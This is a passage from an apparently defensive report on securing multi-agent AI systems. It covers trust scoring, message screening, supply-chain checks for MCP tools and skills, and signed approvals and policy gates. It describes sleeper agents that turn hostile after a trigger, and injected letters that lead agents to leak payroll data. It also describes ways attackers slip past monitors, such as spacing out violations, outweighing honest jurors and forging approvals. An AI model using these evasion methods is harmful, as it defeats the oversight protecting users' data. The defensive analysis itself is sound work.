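Discounting past behavior can also penalize honest partners. If the mail service fails for a few minutes and causes three visible errors in a row, the tool loses its access despite years of good work. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) show that with a decay factor of 0.5, five good acts followed by one bad one leave the score at almost exactly 0.5, whereas the ordinary Beta score would be 0.75. They also prove that this discounting limits how certain the score can become.

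Forgetting also helps an attacker who pauses between violations. After one violation, 37 clean messages bring the score in the office example back above 0.9. The tool could steal every 38th message indefinitely without scoring below 0.47.

There is no generally accepted way to choose the factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a suggestion to use 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of acts over which behaviour stays stable, but they note that nobody explains how to estimate m. If the partner is a sleeper, the attacker sets m by deciding when it turns.

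### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta score without forgetting in a defence aimed at sleepers. The system checks the instructions that agents send each other.

1. A small language model screens each instruction. If the instruction is clearly harmless, the receiving agent carries it out.
2. A doubtful instruction goes to a jury of other agents with relevant expertise and sufficiently high trust scores. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence. A rating above 0.85 is a vote to block.
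3. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, then passes or blocks the instruction.
4. A safe verdict raises the sender's good count. An unsafe verdict raises its bad count by much more.
5. If the sender's score falls below 0.3, the system disconnects it and starts a replacement with the same role but without the old agent's memory.

The weighted vote gives a sleeper an advantage if it sits on the jury. Suppose two honest jurors, each with a trust score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6, vote to block, giving them a combined weight of 0.96. A sleeper with a perfect trust score that claims complete confidence has a weight of 1, so it outvotes them both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the defence assumes most of the selected jurors are honest, but in this example the honest jurors are the majority and are still outvoted.

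The DynaTrust tests used programming tasks with four agent frameworks and five models, the newest from 2025. Some coding agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then sent harmful instructions or code. The tests included one attack trigger for every five ordinary tasks. The blocking rates exclude attacks that the models refused on their own.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
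|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

These results support keeping a history, because isolating an agent after one failed check blocked slightly more attacks but disrupted far more honest work. Blocking rates varied only moderately around the averages, and the lowest for any combination of framework and model was 85.4%.

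Most of the protection came from examining each instruction, though. When Li and colleagues removed only the evolving trust scores, the system still blocked about 80% of attacks on average. The scores raised that by about 12 percentage points and reduced false alarms from 6.6% to about 2%.

A longer test shows that trust scores can be slow to trigger isolation. Over 100 turns, one coding agent mixed 20 attacks with ordinary work. Its score dropped at several turns, including 7 and 34, and partly recovered during harmless work. It fell below the threshold only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226 and the system replaced the agent. The paper's claim that a single malicious act can make trust collapse doesn't fit this case well.

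Li and colleagues don't report how many attacks succeeded before turn 69. The replacement agent blocked an attack at turn 89, so at most 19 of the 20 attacks came before the isolation. If there were 19 and each had an independent 7.6% chance of succeeding (the average failure rate in the main test), the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%.

A trust score alone can't show whether a partner has turned. The score falls when the system judges an instruction unsafe, which normally means the attack has already been caught. If the system judges an attack harmless, it counts the instruction as good, so the most successful attacker may have the best score.

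The replacement also helps against only some kinds of compromise. A new copy of the office executor would not have a hostile letter in its memory, but it would still call the same hostile email tool.

### Trust-Gated Capability Control

An agent can also keep a high average score while failing badly in one respect. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Beta scores for each agent, covering the reliability of its claims, cooperation, adherence to its role, accountability to other agents and compliance with the organisation's rules. Each score gives less weight to older evidence and adds an extra penalty for failures.

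The system first lowers any score that depends on a weak one. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for cooperation but 0.2 for reliable claims, and the designer has set the strength of the dependence to 0.5. The system then lowers the cooperation score to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.2)), or 0.54.

It then combines the five scores in an average that stays close to the lowest. For example, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.76, but their combined score is 0.26 with equal weights and the setting Nipu and colleagues used in their simulation. An agent keeps a permission only while the combined score, and any individual scores the permission requires, stay above set thresholds. The system recalculates the scores at every step, and the deployer can set higher thresholds for riskier permissions. This improves on a single score because an agent can't make up for false claims by being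 pleasant to work with.

Nipu and colleagues also calculate where a score settles if an agent's behaviour stays the same. Let r be its reliability, the share of checks it passes, and w the weight of a failure. Each step adds r to the good count on average and w(1 − r) to the bad count. Forgetting shrinks both counts at the same rate and therefore cancels out, which leaves

T* = r / (r + w(1 − r)).

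If each failure counts three times as much as a success, the trust score of an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If its pass rate drops to 30%, the score eventually falls to about 0.13. The penalty makes an honest but imperfect agent look less reliable than it is. If each failure counted ten times as much, the score of an agent that passes 90% of its checks would settle at only 0.47.

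In the main simulation result, the system withdrew a compromised agent's access an average of 3.1 steps after the agent turned. The simulation ran no language models and drew the result of each check at random. For 80 steps, the simulated agent passed about 90% of its checks on every measure. After that, its claims passed only 30% of the time, while it still passed 93% of its cooperation checks. The system withdrew access when the combined score fell below 0.55.

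Access may have ended so quickly partly because the combined score was already close to the threshold before the compromise. This seems likely because, with the simulation's forgetting factor of 0.985, the score for reliable claims would take about ten steps to fall from 0.75 to 0.55 on its own. If so, an honest agent with a few unlucky checks might also lose access, but Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

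The simulation also assumes that a compromised agent gets visibly worse on something the system measures, and the proof that access will end depends on the same assumption. An email tool that secretly copies messages, as postmark-mcp did, can still make accurate claims, cooperate and stick to its apparent role.

Even a check that recognised the theft would usually come too late to stop a single act. An agent that has settled at 0.75 falls only to about 0.72 after one failed check, still well above 0.55. Even if the penalty were large enough to end access at once, the tool would lose its token only after it had sent the payroll file. A score can limit an attacker who needs to act many times, but an attacker who needs to act only once can accept losing the score afterwards.

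### Judging the message

A system can instead judge each message on its content, so a good record gives the sender no advantage. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) do this in *To trust or not to trust* using attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier piece of text influences a language model's next output. They found that misleading or defective messages produced different patterns of attention from sound ones.

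The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, most of which had exactly one defect. A message could be false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained a simple statistical classifier for each defect on the model's attention patterns. The system blocks a message if any classifier's score exceeds its threshold. It sends messages of uncertain accuracy to another model that can search the web, because attention patterns alone were a poor guide to whether a statement was true.

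In tests with four kinds of attack, the method detected 77–90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7–10% of messages on tasks that the agents solved correctly. GPT-4o detected only 50–68% when asked to rate the messages. In one test on physics questions, an attack meant to make the agents refuse their task succeeded 94.6% of the time without the method and 23.5% with it.

The system also removes an agent if it flags more than 80% of the agent's messages over the latest 20 queries. In tests, this rule found every malicious agent and removed no honest ones, but those attackers misbehaved persistently. An agent that attacked in half of its messages would probably stay. He and colleagues argue that the message check would still catch an agent that builds trust first and attacks later, but they didn't test this.

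The argument by He and colleagues is sound about the sender's reputation, but an attack still has to look like a bad message to be caught. "Please attach the payroll file to Dana's email" is clear, relevant to the task, grammatically correct and free of false statements. A tool that secretly adds a copy address may send the other agents no suspicious message. He and colleagues also consider it unrealistic that an attacker could test messages against the system until one passed. This seems too optimistic, because they released their data and code and the classifiers run on an open model, so an attacker could build a similar system and practise on that.

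### Borrowing a good reputation

An attacker may also use a reputation earned elsewhere. Suppose the office keeps a separate score for each kind of work. An agent with little experience of a task would have an unreliable score, so the system could borrow evidence from related tasks. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, show how this can go wrong. Their basic score is an average of the agent's results, in which results from related tasks have a smaller weight, β. If an agent has n perfect results on an easy task and has never done the harder one, its score for the harder task is

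(β × n × 1) / (β × n) = 1.

Both β and n cancel, so a single success on the easy task gives the agent a perfect score for work it has never done. In one test, an attacker used this to get assigned tasks it couldn't do. The average gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct experience limits the attack, but the attacker can get around this by first gaining some direct experience. Beta's starting counts would also help a little. With β at 0.1, one borrowed success would give a score of only 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, though a hundred would give 0.92. For access to payroll, the office should probably ignore a tool's record of delivering weather forecasts.

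A poorly rated agent can also act through a highly rated one. The threat catalogue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes an attack in which a compromised agent with a low reputation places instructions in data that a reputable agent reads and passes on. This is another confused deputy attack, though the catalogue doesn't measure how often it works. If the office researcher has a score of 0.2 and the supervisor 0.95, the executor may ignore a request from the researcher but obey the same request when the supervisor repeats it. If someone later detects the attack, the system may lower the honest supervisor's score.

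Influence can travel the same way through a discussion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that a simple model of human opinion closely matched how groups of language-model agents changed their answers. In the model, each agent repeatedly averages its own view with the views of agents it listens to, and may also hold on to its original view. Suppose an insider never changes its mind, and neither the supervisor nor the executor holds on to its original view. Each round, the supervisor moves 10% of the way towards the insider, and the executor moves halfway towards the supervisor. After 20 rounds, the executor has moved about 85% of the way to the insider's view, although it gives the insider's own messages no weight.

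Abedini and colleagues propose weighting each agent's influence on the others by its accuracy. One version sets these weights during warm-up questions and then freezes them, so a sleeper only has to answer the warm-up correctly. Another keeps updating them on 20% of the questions, so it may detect a later change. If the supervisor in the example moved only 1% of the way towards the insider each round, it would have moved about 18% of the way after 20 rounds, compared with 88% before. Lower trust therefore slows the insider but doesn't stop it if the discussion continues long enough.

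The office could instead give each message the lowest score of any agent or document that contributed to it. The researcher's request would then no longer benefit from the supervisor's reputation. But software outside the models would have to track those contributions, because a model can't reliably report which text influenced its answer. The rule would also give a low score to most of the office's legitimate work, since even the email with Dana's delivery date depends on a letter from a stranger.

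## What do signing, review and registries establish before a component is installed?

A trust score can fall only after a component has misused its access, but the office can also check a component before giving it any. Most of these checks come from ordinary software distribution and rely on two kinds of evidence, hashes and build provenance. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Build provenance is a signed statement from a build system that names the source code and steps used to produce a file.

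| Check | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the signing key approved this exact file | A hostile developer; a thief who can sign |
| Build provenance | A named build system made the file from named source code | Hostile source code; a takeover of the build system |
| Fixed version with a recorded hash | The file is the one the office originally chose | Hostile code already in that file; changes on a remote server |
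| Waiting period before updates | The version has been public for a set time without being withdrawn | Any attack that stays hidden for longer |
| Internal mirror of approved versions | Someone at the office admitted this file | Whatever the approval missed; a takeover of the mirror |
| Automated scanning | The file matched none of the scanner's warning signs | New or well-disguised attacks; later changes |
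| Human review | A person read this version and found no reason to refuse it | Well-hidden code; later changes |

None of these checks stops a hostile letter from deceiving an agent.

### When a thief can sign

To sign a release, the developer's software computes the package's hash and combines it with a private key that only the developer should hold. The office's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone without the private key has altered the package. For example, if Cursor's editor had required Anthropic's signature, it should have rejected the Claude Code extension that the attacker altered in the marketplace's cache.

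Suppose a thief gets into the publishing account of the email tool's developer. If the developer keeps the signing key on a separate device, the thief can upload a hostile version but can't sign it. The office's software will reject that version, as long as it accepts only the old key. But if the publishing service signs for whoever is logged in, or lets the account holder register a new key, the thief can get a valid signature for the hostile version, so the signature shows only that someone logged in to the account. A thief who breaks into a build system that holds the key can also sign a hostile version.

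A signature doesn't establish the signer's intentions either. Jia Tan had the XZ Utils project's permission to sign releases and signed both of the backdoored ones.

Build provenance shows only whether a file matches the source code that people can read. Docker (2025) ties each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific commit, a recorded state of the source code. Reviewers then know which code to inspect, but they still have to inspect it to find out whether it is safe.

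### Fixed versions and late repairs

If the office pins the email tool to one version and records its hash, its software will refuse any other file. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the line in 1.0.16 that copied every message to the developer, but anyone who first installed and pinned 1.0.16 would have kept sending those copies.

Pinning a component to one version also keeps out later fixes. TrendAI's attack on a support desk used a package flaw that other researchers had already published, and people could still download the package months later. An office that had pinned that version would have stayed vulnerable until someone there chose a new one.

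As a compromise, the office can accept updates automatically once they have been public for, say, seven days, in the hope that someone else finds any hostile code first. The known cases give mixed support for this. The altered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, so a seven-day wait would have kept it out if the wait were counted from when the file changed. If it were counted from the version's original release, an altered copy of an older version would have passed. The hostile postmark-mcp release disappeared after about eight days, possibly just after the wait would have ended. The XZ Utils backdoor went unreported for 33 days.

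Waiting a week to install a release reduces the risk from hostile releases but leaves flaws unrepaired for longer. As an example with invented figures, suppose one release in 1,000 is hostile and other people expose 80% of hostile releases within a week. Waiting then reduces the risk per release by 0.08 percentage points. Suppose also that one release in 20 repairs a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of using against the office in any given week. Waiting then adds 0.05 points of risk, so it is slightly worthwhile overall. If the weekly chance of attack is 2%, waiting adds 0.10 points, and the office does better to update at once.

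The office could let urgent fixes skip the waiting period, but an attacker can label a malicious update an urgent fix, so someone should read what changed. This is often much less work than reading the whole package. For example, Snyk compared two versions of postmark-mcp and found only one notable change.

An internal mirror is a private store from which every machine in the office installs its software. It puts these decisions in one place, but it also keeps a bad version available after the public registry has withdrawn it, until someone at the office deletes it.

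### Descriptions, skills and remote tools

Because text alone can misdirect an agent, the office should also record hashes for descriptions, skills and project instruction files, and treat any change in wording as a new version. Pinning the package version doesn't prevent a rug pull. The Model Context Protocol also lets a server announce changes to its list of tools during a session. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a session attack that could leave a user with tools they didn't know were enabled. A skill may also tell the agent to fetch instructions from a web page, and the skill's hash doesn't cover those instructions.

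With a remotely hosted tool, the office has no program file to check. The tool's developer can add a hidden copy address on the server without changing the name, web address or description. Comparing the description with a recorded version would reveal a change of wording but not this theft. The problem existed before agents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Alexa voice assistant skills that found changes to the software behind skills after approval. The office can avoid the problem by running a reviewed copy of the tool on its own systems, if the developer offers one, but it would then have to install repairs itself.

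### What registries check

The official MCP Registry, still in preview at the end of November 2026, verifies that a publisher controls the name they publish under. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a developer who logs in through GitHub can publish only under a name containing their username. A developer who proves control of a web domain can use names based on it. To publish under an organisation's name, a developer must now be an owner of its GitHub account, whereas membership used to be enough.

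This rule would have made postmark-mcp easier to recognise as an imitation, because its author couldn't have used a name built on Postmark's domain. Users would still have had to read the full name and know which domain was Postmark's. The rule doesn't protect against a hostile developer with a genuine account, or an attacker who has taken one over.

The registry stores descriptions and addresses of servers but not their code. An entry may contain only the web address of a remote server, and the registry also accepts closed-source servers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its entries. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed entry remains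 readable with the status "deleted", so a marketplace that ignores the status could keep offering it.

GitHub runs a separate registry, and its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish in the official registry first and then email GitHub to request inclusion. When the security vendor OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries, nine accepted it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* names GitHub's registry as an exception, which suggests that screening submissions is feasible.

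ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, examines skills before publishing them. According to Koc and colleagues, three scanners inspect each skill, then a language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, gives a verdict based on their results and other information. Signing was still a proposal when they wrote. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that 99.82% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 named an owner, although a named account isn't necessarily a verified person or company.

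User feedback adds little assurance, because about 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could analyse, 85% contained text that indicated a privileged action, such as running commands or reading credentials. Such text is often legitimate, but it is common enough that most skills are worth checking.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how many malicious skills the available scanners catch and how many harmless ones they wrongly flag.

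| Benchmark and scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*: Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*: YARA | 91% | 82% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown*: OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*: Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*: SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*: SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
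| *MaliciousSkillBench*: simple word-based classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Cisco's scanner performed very differently in the two benchmarks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and turned the number of alerts into a verdict using a threshold chosen on separate development samples. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested other skills and ran the scanner at a fixed setting. A product's catch rate therefore means little without the threshold and the test set. No scanner in either benchmark caught most malicious skills without also flagging more than half of the harmless ones. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner made it worse on both counts. It caught 85% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 67% of harmless ones, though a stronger model might do better.

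False alarms matter because most skills are probably harmless. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner that catches 91% of the malicious skills and flags 55% of the rest raises about 5,536 alarms, of which only 91 (1.6%) are correct. At the stricter setting, it catches 2.5% of the malicious skills and flags 1.1% of the rest, so it raises about 111 alarms, of which two or three are correct. An office that installs five skills can investigate every alarm, so the more sensitive setting may suit it, even though that setting would raise too many alarms for the registry to investigate.

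Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's own scanners against human judgement. Two experienced reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. A language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus engines, flagged 25%, and a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns in code and text flagged 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. Their standard covered more than malice, including privacy concerns. The sample came from just 276 skills, all unchanged since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

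The three scanners rarely all flagged the same skill. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed, 24,148 had at least one flag and only 446 had three. Blocking every flagged skill would remove over a third of the skills, while blocking only those with three flags would let almost everything through. *Context Matters* (2026) found similar results on skills.sh, where five scanners analysed the same 27,111 skills and all five flagged only 33 of them.

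Some of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal searches files for malware, while SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, checks a skill's instructions for risks such as excessive authority. Koc and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. However, SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the much larger group that ClawHub judged suspicious. These figures can't show how accurate the scanners are, because the model that produced ClawHub's verdicts was given the scanners' results. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation.

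ClawHub grew by 31,776 listings in 91 days, or about 350 a day. At 20 minutes each, human review of the new listings alone would take about 116 hours of work every day, and updates would add to that. The office has far less to review, since it needs to read only what it intends to install.

### The dispute over local MCP servers

An application can start an MCP server as a program on its own machine. It passes a command, usually from a configuration file, to the MCP developer kit, which runs the command and connects to the server. But the kit runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start a server, the application gets an error only after the command has run.

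In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a design flaw. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and sent developers over 30 reports, and ten of the resulting vulnerabilities received official identifiers. They estimate that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. The 150 million downloads they cite don't measure how many systems an attacker could reach.

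Anthropic, which created the protocol, told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because changing the file "requires explicit user permission", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Others replied similarly. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes LangChain, which makes software for building agents, as saying that application authors must check input from untrusted sources.

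Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* contains the best argument for Anthropic's position. A local server can already run any code once somebody starts it, and the kit's local connection "is not a sandbox". Blocking strange commands would therefore do little against an attacker who hides hostile code in an ordinary-looking server. One of OX's own examples supports this. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed this restriction in one step because an allowed command could run others.

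OX Security draws the opposite conclusion from Flowise, that leaving each developer to write a filter doesn't work. Its best argument is that one change to the kit would reach all the developers' products, whereas tens of thousands of developers would otherwise each have to notice the danger. OX suggested that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them. Alternatively, the kit could run arbitrary commands only if the developer had switched on an option whose name warned of the danger.

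The two sides also disagree about whose permission counts. The person who approves a command on a laptop usually bears the risk, but on a web platform a customer may supply the command while the platform's owner bears the risk and approves nothing. Anthropic's answer about permission doesn't fit what happened with either Letta AI or the Windsurf editor. Letta AI's website offered customers only remote connections, but its server also accepted local ones, which let OX run commands on it. In Windsurf, hostile web content led the agent to add a server to its configuration file, and the command ran without further action by the user.

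Both cases still involved mistakes in the applications, so the problem is not entirely a flaw in the protocol. The application's developer knows where a command came from, but the kit doesn't have that information. Still, Anthropic could probably have added the warning option with little effort, and it would have alerted developers before they released their products. It would have helped less with anyone who copied the setting from a tutorial without reading it.

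After OX's report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with local connections. *Security Best Practices* requires applications that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the full command, warn that it runs code and get explicit approval. It recommends but does not require running the server in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, the proposal behind the approval rule, notes that VS Code and Cursor already asked for consent. The rule is part of a technical standard and has no legal force of its own. Since it applies to one-click installation, it probably doesn't cover a web platform that accepts commands from its customers.

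Guidance from industry bodies is voluntary too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity and verification controls among the threats to MCP systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the risks of agent skills separately. Koc and colleagues cite OWASP's description of skills as the layer that determines what an agent does with its tools. This is a reason to review a skill's wording as carefully as its code.

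## Which checks stop a compromised agent's request from being carried out?

Even if the office checks its components carefully before installing them, one may turn hostile later, or a letter may deceive an agent. The office therefore also needs to check each action when an agent requests it.

As in the *CONTINUITY* design, a language model may propose an action, but ordinary code decides whether to execute it. The code receives the action's name and scope, meaning the files, addresses and accounts it would involve. It doesn't receive the supplier's letter or the researcher's summary, so their wording can't affect its decision. Several research systems work this way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one called CapScope, which sets an upper limit on access for the whole task, gives each agent its own permissions within that limit and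 checks every tool call against them.

The executor must not be able to bypass the code that performs the check. If it has the email tool's token in its own settings, it can call the tool directly, without the check.

### One email, two checks

Suppose the office puts a small program, the gate, between the executor and the email tool, and gives the gate the tool's token. The email with Dana's delivery date then goes through these steps:

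1. The validator approves the email. Its software writes an approval that names the task, the action, the recipient and the attachments (none), and adds a random number that it will never use again.
2. The software computes a signature from the approval and the signing key. Any change to the approval would make the signature invalid.
3. The executor gives the gate the approval and the email. The gate checks the signature, compares the email with the approval and confirms that nobody has used the random number before.
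4. The gate looks up the action in a written policy, whatever the approval says. For example, the policy may allow delivery notices to any client on the project's list, without attachments.
5. If both checks pass, the gate calls the email tool.

If the letter leads the executor to attach the payroll file, the email no longer matches the approval and fails the check in step 3. It also fails that check if the executor reuses yesterday's approval. Someone who stole the signing key could write a valid approval for the payroll file and pass step 3, but the policy in step 4 would still block the attachment.

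Safin and colleagues signed approvals with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to make and check a signature. Anyone who can check an approval can therefore also forge one, so the office should keep the key from the executor.

### What stopped the hostile validator

Safin and colleagues tested both checks on their four-agent system, using Gemma 4 31B. Their 60 tasks covered 13 kinds of action, and three runs with different random seeds gave 72 trials of unsafe tasks in each condition. The hostile validator got every unsafe action executed without the checks and none with both on. All the safe tasks still went through with both checks on.

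The validator remained compromised throughout and approved every unsafe task. Safin and colleagues therefore report separately how often attacks bypassed the validator's review and how often unsafe actions were executed. A reader who saw only the 0% execution rate might conclude that the validator was working.

In another test, run with only one seed, the checks were switched on one at a time against an attacker who held the signing key.

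| Checks in use | Unsafe actions executed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed approval only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The signature check blocked no attacks because the attacker could produce a valid signature. A signature shows where an approval came from, but not whether the action is permitted. The check should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, though the Safin et al. paper didn't test that separately.

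The checks did not stop the validator from rejecting legitimate tasks after it read a forged approval. It blocked 49.1% of them with the checks and 59% without. The checks act only after the validator has approved something, so the difference comes from the large variation between runs.

To reduce these rejections, Safin and colleagues added a filter between the researcher and the validator: another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that someone had already reviewed or approved the task. Wrongful blocking fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the validator approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), up from none. The policy check stopped all three; without it, the filter would have made the system somewhat less secure.

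Safin and colleagues tested the filter separately on 60 clean and 60 forged inputs, and it classified all of them correctly. The forgeries were easy to detect because each contained explicit claims of approval, high confidence and a reliable origin. The filter would probably miss subtler forgeries more often.

### How much the 0% proves

The main policy in the experiment copied the safety labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so it was bound to block every unsafe task if the code worked. Safin and colleagues therefore wrote a second policy, a list of permitted combinations of action and scope, without using the labels. It also blocked every unsafe action. But the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, so they probably had the same dangers in mind each time.

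The experiment also contained only 24 different unsafe tasks, and repeating them with new seeds added no new kinds of danger. If the tasks were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, catching all 24 would show with 95% confidence that the policy misses fewer than about 12% of unsafe actions. They weren't a random sample, so the true miss rate could be higher.

The result supports the basic design. The policy check never reads the retrieved text, so it makes no difference how cleverly an attacker deceives the validator. The people who write a policy may still fail to think of the right actions to forbid.

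### Harm that a policy check lets through

If the researcher reports the wrong delivery date, the email to Dana still complies with the policy. The gate also can't stop the email tool from adding a hidden recipient after it receives a permitted call, as postmark-mcp did.

Harm can also result from several steps that are each permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file contains the data the user prohibited the agent from sending.

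Catching this requires a check that remembers earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks which sources each file came from. If an agent makes a file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, its recorded ancestry L(z′) includes the ancestry of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The monitor then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown, meaning that the record is incomplete. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violating requests. When it blocked violations and unknown actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

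A policy also depends on accurate tool descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model use tools' descriptions to sort them into categories such as deleting or sending, so that one rule could cover a whole category. In a simulation, a rule against a category failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools but no dishonest descriptions, and those could make the results worse. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The office has few enough tools to categorise them by hand.

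### Passing on a narrower permission

When the supervisor starts a subagent, the easiest option is to give it all of the employee's access. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposed design for delegation between agents, notes that this violates least privilege.

Delegation is safer when each agent passes on narrower permissions than it holds. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a permission should name the resource, the operation, any limits on values, an expiry time, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it needs. For example, the supervisor might have permission to email the project's clients today and allow the executor to send one message to Dana within the next hour, with no attachments and no right to delegate further.

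Whoever receives the executor's request has to verify the whole chain of permissions behind it. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the permission it passes on. The verifier works back from the last permission to the first, checking that each has a valid signature, is no broader than the one before it in the chain, and has not been revoked. If the office revokes the supervisor's permission, the executor's stops working too.

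*CAPMAS* uses macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict but not widen. To add a restriction, the holder uses the token's current signature, s₀, as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only to Dana")

The holder passes on the signature s₁ but not s₀. The recipient can't compute s₀ from s₁, so it can't remove the restriction. The service that issued the token has the original key and can recompute each signature in turn.

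Narrowing a token's permissions limits what a compromised executor can do, but it helps much less if the supervisor is compromised, because the supervisor can pass on any permission it holds. Narrowing also doesn't establish which permissions a request needs. Something still has to translate "email Dana the delivery date" into a recipient, an operation and a time limit, and if it misreads the request, the token may be valid but too broad.

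*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus. There is still no established way to write a task description that is both precise enough for software and understandable to users.

### What MCP and OAuth require

OAuth is a common standard by which a service issues a token that lets a program act for a user. The Model Context Protocol's rules for remote servers build on it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), published on 28 July, makes these rules optional and recommends that local servers get their credentials from their environment instead.

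If an office uses the rules, its software must specify which MCP server a token is for when requesting it, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a token it receives to another service, so the email tool must get a separate token from the mail service. Otherwise, one stolen token could work in both places, and the mail service might not be able to tell the tool from the office.

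These rules restrict where a token works, while its scopes, labels such as "files:read", determine what it permits there. Programs should request only the scopes they need. If a later action needs another scope, the program should request a new token that covers the old scopes and the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks may run for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. Adding scopes in this way is practical, but it works against least privilege, because an executor that needed the payroll folder once at nine o'clock could still have access to it in the afternoon.

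OAuth also has a procedure for exchanging tokens when one program acts for another, and the new token can record the chain of agents. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in this procedure: the record doesn't show what limits each agent imposed, the delegating agent doesn't sign anything, and the procedure can't pause to ask the user for consent. The paper proposes adding a signed entry for each delegation, with a scope no wider than the previous entry's.

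*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a more serious weakness, disclosed in February 2026. A compromised program in the middle of a chain can submit two tokens from different delegations. The server may then issue a token for a delegation that never happened, and, like the hostile validator's forged approvals, that token carries a genuine signature.

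### Proposals for agent identity

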